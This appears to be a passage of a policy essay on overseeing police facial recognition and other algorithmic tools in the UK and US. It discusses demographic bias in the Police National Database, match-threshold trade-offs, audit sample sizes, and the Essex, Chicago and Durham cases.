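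A tool is hard to withdraw once officers depend on it, so a gatekeeper could approve a pilot only until a fixed date and write down beforehand what error rate or lack of benefit would count as failure. The tool would switch off on that date unless the force published the pilot's results and the gatekeeper voted to keep it.

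## Revisiting assumptions after deployment

When a force approves a tool, it makes assumptions about crowds, cameras, databases and staff that can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. Assumptions that held in one place, such as Croydon, may also be wrong in another, such as Bedford. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives a consultancy's count of 613 live facial recognition deployments in England and Wales up to September 2025, 463 of them since the start of 2024. According to the ICO, many of the forces that recently adopted the cameras had never used them in public before.

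### A register of assumptions

When a force approves a system, it could list its assumptions in a register. Each entry would include a measurement, how often to repeat it, and an event that would bring the next review forward. The example below is for facial recognition, and its intervals are only suggestions.

| Assumption | Measurement | Interval | Trigger for an early review |
|---|---|---|---|
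| Base rate: enough wanted people pass the cameras | True alerts per 100,000 faces at each site | Monthly | A new kind of location |
| Image quality: pictures are as good as in the tests | Share of faces that are too small, dark or blurred | Monthly | New cameras, or a move to night-time use |
| Threshold: it gives the expected hits and false matches | Tests with volunteers on the watchlist and with known lookalikes | Six months | Any change to the threshold or software |
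| Watchlist accuracy: police still have grounds to seek each person | Random entries compared with current court and police records | Weekly | One stop based on an outdated entry |
| Equal errors: no group suffers many more than another | Hits and false matches for each group in a controlled test | Yearly | A new algorithm, or a lopsided run of false alerts |
| Staff behaviour: people check matches properly | Share of planted errors caught, and of arrests with independent evidence on file | Three months | One arrest without independent evidence |
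| Benefit: the tool solves cases that would otherwise go unsolved | Comparison with similar cases that did not use it | Yearly | Searches double without more cases solved |

Poor images on either side of a facial recognition comparison can spoil the result. In Scotland, an official review found that a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial recognition. Biometric Update attributes the 2% match rate to such images in *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. A force that checked only its CCTV stills would have missed the problem.

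The benefit of automated searches is harder to measure, because arrest totals include people whom detectives would have found anyway. For less urgent crimes, a force could run a randomly chosen half of its approved searches immediately and the rest after three weeks of ordinary investigation. If detectives had by then identified nearly as many suspects in the delayed half as in the immediate half, the searches would be adding little.

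The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias from the technology, its training data or the watchlist. But these tests are of little use unless someone has to act on the results.

### The bias in the Police National Database

The Home Office commissioned a test of the database's face-matching software in winter 2023, during a drive to increase searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, split equally among Asian, black and white people, and between men and women. The researchers left out the volunteer's own picture in 3,914 of the searches, so any face scoring above the threshold was a false match.

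At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7 per cent of those searches gave a false match. The rate was 0.04 per cent for white volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for black volunteers. For black women it was 9.9 per cent, against 0.4 per cent for black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

The person at risk is the stranger whose custody photograph the software returns, who is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory calculated which groups these strangers would come from if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up about 69 per cent of the arrests in its figures but 29 per cent of the strangers at the top of the list. Black women made up 1 per cent of the arrests and 9 per cent of the strangers. In practice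 the imbalance could be smaller or larger, because the real database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

The false-match rates are also a poor guide to real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, unlike many CCTV stills, and the Police National Database holds about a hundred times as many faces as the test did.

The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, and its ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs had learned of it in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that gave a possible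 match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council lowered the threshold again.

Accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey place the reversal in the month after the council's order, which they seem to date to September. According to Biometric Update's account of the inspectorate's report, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and reduced it later that month.

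The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, some 20 months after the Home Office first saw the draft. The regulator called this "disappointing", given its regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

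The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the police's setting. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting is about 0.8 or lower, a range in which the false matches were very unequal.

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with settings that showed no significant demographic differences, and that police would test it early in 2026. The trial was still under way in November, according to LBC. The replacement comes from Idemia, a French company, and will run in a new national facial recognition system that the inspectorate wants in place by December 2027. If police keep using the old algorithm until then, they will have used it for more than three and a half years after the Home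 Office first learned of the bias.

### False matches against lost leads

Police chiefs had a real reason to worry about the higher threshold. Let $m$ be the share of searches in which the offender is in the database, $\Delta h$ the fall in the hit rate when the threshold rises, and $\Delta f$ the fall in the false-match rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{right matches lost}}{\text{false matches avoided}} = \frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta f}$$

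If the offender is in the database half the time, the laboratory's results give these figures for every 10,000 searches:

| Rise in threshold | Right matches lost | Searches with a false match avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 15 | 975 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 25 | 520 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 80 | 125 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 275 | 10 |

The first two increases in the match threshold lose very few leads. The last would be worthwhile only if a false match did more than 27 times as much harm as a lost lead, which is unlikely when an operator can still reject the match. An intermediate threshold of 0.85 looks promising in laboratory tests, where the software still found 97.4 per cent of the people it should have. The best threshold for CCTV pictures may be quite different, because poorer pictures produce lower scores.

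The police figures do not show how many right matches the higher threshold lost. For every 100 searches, 42 fewer gave a possible match, but some of those 42 would have pointed only to the wrong people. Police could have measured the loss by taking closed cases in which DNA had identified the offender, searching the original pictures at both thresholds and counting how often each returned that person. They seem instead to have relied on the number of leads, which falls whether the lost leads are right or wrong.

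Elected representatives, more than the laboratory or police chiefs, should decide how many leads are worth losing to avoid a false match. Police chiefs hear about lost leads from detectives but rarely hear from the people falsely matched. Parliament could set a maximum false-match rate that applied to the worst-affected group as well as to the average, and an independent regulator could then approve and publish the threshold. The limit could be looser for murder than for shoplifting, because losing a lead matters more in a murder case.

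PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), a submission by academics who study police AI, proposes that an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses in advance. A single approval would not have been enough here, because the police later changed the threshold twice. The approval would have to cover a particular threshold and lapse if the police changed it. Police chiefs could reasonably object that an urgent investigation can't wait for a regulator, so the rules could let them lower the threshold for a single case and report it within days.

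### Why ordinary feedback misleads

Feedback from daily work pushes the match threshold in opposite directions for the two kinds of facial recognition. Complaints about live cameras tend to concern false alerts, so they create pressure to raise the threshold, while complaints about database searches tend to come from detectives whose searches returned nothing, so they create pressure to lower it.

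Matches that nobody pursues also distort the record. Suppose a force receives 100 possible matches. Detectives follow up 30 and find that 12 are right, so they might report a success rate of 40 per cent. But the rate across all 100 would be 12 per cent if the other 70 were all wrong, and 82 per cent if they were all right. Detectives probably pursue the most promising matches, so the true rate may well be below 40 per cent.

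To narrow the range, the force could choose 20 of the 70 at random and look into them. It should start with checks that don't disturb anyone, such as whether the person was in prison on the day of the crime.

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury two months later. Because forces' records had gaps, the earlier lack of reports was weak evidence that the searches were safe.

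### Auditing one file in a hundred

Forces must audit 1 per cent of their retrospective searches. The inspectorate's 2026 report, as quoted by LBC, gives the results from figures held by the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
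| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These figures cover all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 demonstrably did what the rule required. Some of the 22 may have carried out an audit but failed to report it properly. Even so, the council could not have relied on these returns to find out whether lowering the threshold had led to more bad searches.

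Even full compliance would reveal little about the smaller forces. If an auditor examines $n$ random files and finds no errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

In the year to March 2026, two forces each made more than 25,000 searches and several made fewer than 1,000. A one per cent audit of 25,000 searches covers 250 files. If it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 300 faulty searches. For a force with 1,000 searches, the same audit covers ten files, and the true rate could be as high as about 26 per cent even if all ten are clean. If one search in 20 were faulty, an auditor who checked ten would find no errors about 60 per cent of the time.

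The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reports 31,078 database searches by the Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 1,727 by South Wales Police. If each force had audited 1 per cent of its searches and found no errors, the Metropolitan Police could have concluded that its error rate was below 1 per cent, but South Wales's could still have been as high as 16 per cent.

Auditing a fixed number of files would work better than auditing a fixed percentage. If auditors found no errors in about 300 files, they could conclude that the error rate was below 1 per cent, whatever the size of the force. A small force might struggle to check that many, but it could share auditors with its neighbours. Small forces could also pool their files, with ten from each of 25 forces giving 250, but one careless force could easily go unnoticed.

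Forces should review every arrest that began with a match, in addition to the random sample. A random sample consists mostly of searches that led nowhere, and an auditor could read hundreds of them without finding a wrongful arrest. The file must record what happened after the match. Otherwise the auditor can tell whether the detective had a proper reason to search, but not whether the software found the right person. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors praised West Yorkshire's FaceReveal software for managing and analysing searches, so at least one force already has a suitable system.

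### Essex, Chicago and Durham

Essex Police paused their live facial recognition cameras in 2025 because of a test they had commissioned. According to the evidence list in an equality assessment by Essex Police (2026), the supplier had given them American test results from 2022 when they chose the system. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* notes that the force had also taken a threshold from tests of a different company's software. Algorithms score matches on different scales, so a score of 0.6 from one can't be interpreted on the scale of another.

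Researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's facial recognition cameras in Chelmsford. At the operating threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and black people more often than other groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system misidentified six people, four of them black, although only a quarter of the actors were black. If race made no difference to misidentification, four or more of the six would be black about one time in 27.

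The National Physical Laboratory then tested the same company's software on recorded footage. It found a hit rate of 89 per cent at the same threshold, with no statistically significant difference between groups. The national police scientific adviser saw no case for a threshold above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have raised the identification rate by 1.7 percentage points, but he thought this was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms.

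Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April 2026 with revised procedures and the same threshold of 55. The force said that neither study had found disproportionate false identifications, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge result, although the numbers were small. It did not explain why the system had found 89 per cent of people in one test but half in the Cambridge test. The Cambridge test may be the better guide to the force's own vans and streets. If so, the cameras miss about half of the wanted people who pass, and the force should revise its estimate of their benefit even if it is satisfied that they are fair.

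The results since then look good but are weak evidence that the system has improved. The supplier reports no false alerts in 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The force's earlier rate was one false alert in about 383,000 faces, so a system that had not improved would have a 40 per cent chance of producing none among 353,000.

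Evidence alone did not end Chicago's use of gunshot detection. The city extended its ShotSpotter contract in December 2020, eight months before its Inspector General reported that alerts seldom led to evidence of a gun crime. Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and the city switched the system off in September 2024, although most councillors wanted to keep it. They feared that without the system, police would reach gunshot victims more slowly when nobody called the emergency services. The Inspector General's count of evidence at the scene could not measure that delay.

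Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool predicted whether people in custody would reoffend within two years, to help officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. It was trained on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Its accuracy was about 69 per cent on those records but about 63 per cent on records from 2013, before officers had started to use it. Durham abandoned the tool in 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and meet legal and ethical requirements. A force that considers only the purchase price when it approves a tool may later have to neglect or withdraw it.

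Essex Police acted on a test within months, while Chicago took three years and acted only after a change of mayor. The Essex test was easier to act on because the force had commissioned it and could pause the cameras without outside approval. That independence also let the force decide for itself when the doubts were resolved.

### Expiry dates

When a tool's approval expires, those who want to keep it have to make the case for renewal. Without an expiry date, critics have to gather enough evidence to stop it, usually from records that the police control. In Chicago, the mayor was able to act by declining to renew the contract when it ended.

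But officials had already extended the same contract past one expiry date, and they did so early, without waiting for the Inspector General. At each renewal, the gatekeeper could therefore ask for up-to-date measurements from the register and require the force to show that it can work without the tool. The force could do this by switching the tool off for a few randomly chosen weeks each year, which would also help to measure the tool's benefit.

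An expiry date can also do harm if a late report or a political quarrel causes a useful tool to lapse. A short wind-down period would protect investigations already under way. In Detroit, the court's power to enforce the facial recognition rules expires in 2028, but the police's permission to use the technology does not. It would be safer for both to end together.

A small force may also reach a fixed renewal date before it has scanned enough faces to judge the system. Its approval could last for two years or one million faces, whichever came first. At renewal, the force could combine its results with those from other forces using the same software and settings, but it would have to get any remaining evidence from controlled tests.

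### Evidence for less human review

Reviews usually add checks, but they should also be able to remove one that only takes up officers' time and gives false reassurance.

Suppose a police force has two people review each live alert and wants to know whether it needs the second reviewer. It could plant false alerts until the first reviewer had wrongly passed 300 of them, then count how many the second stopped. The force should keep the second reviewer if they stopped 90, but could give them other work if they stopped none, because their true catch rate would then be below 1 per cent.

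A force could test an automatic check in the same way, by having software and an officer each compare cars with their registration records. If, in 3,000 alerts, the officer caught no mistakes that the software had missed, such misses would occur in fewer than one alert in 1,000. That would be good enough for sending a patrol to look at a car, but not for ordering a family out of it at gunpoint.

These tests can't justify dropping the search for independent evidence before an arrest, because they measure only how well someone compares faces or checks a car. To relax the requirement, a force would need to follow a large number of arrests to their outcome and show that that search had almost never cleared anyone.

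It should take less evidence to restore a check than to remove it. One wrongful arrest, a new software version or a marked fall in image quality should be enough to bring it back while the force investigates. The force should also continue to fully review a random 5% of alerts. Otherwise its count of mistakes may fall because nobody is looking for them.
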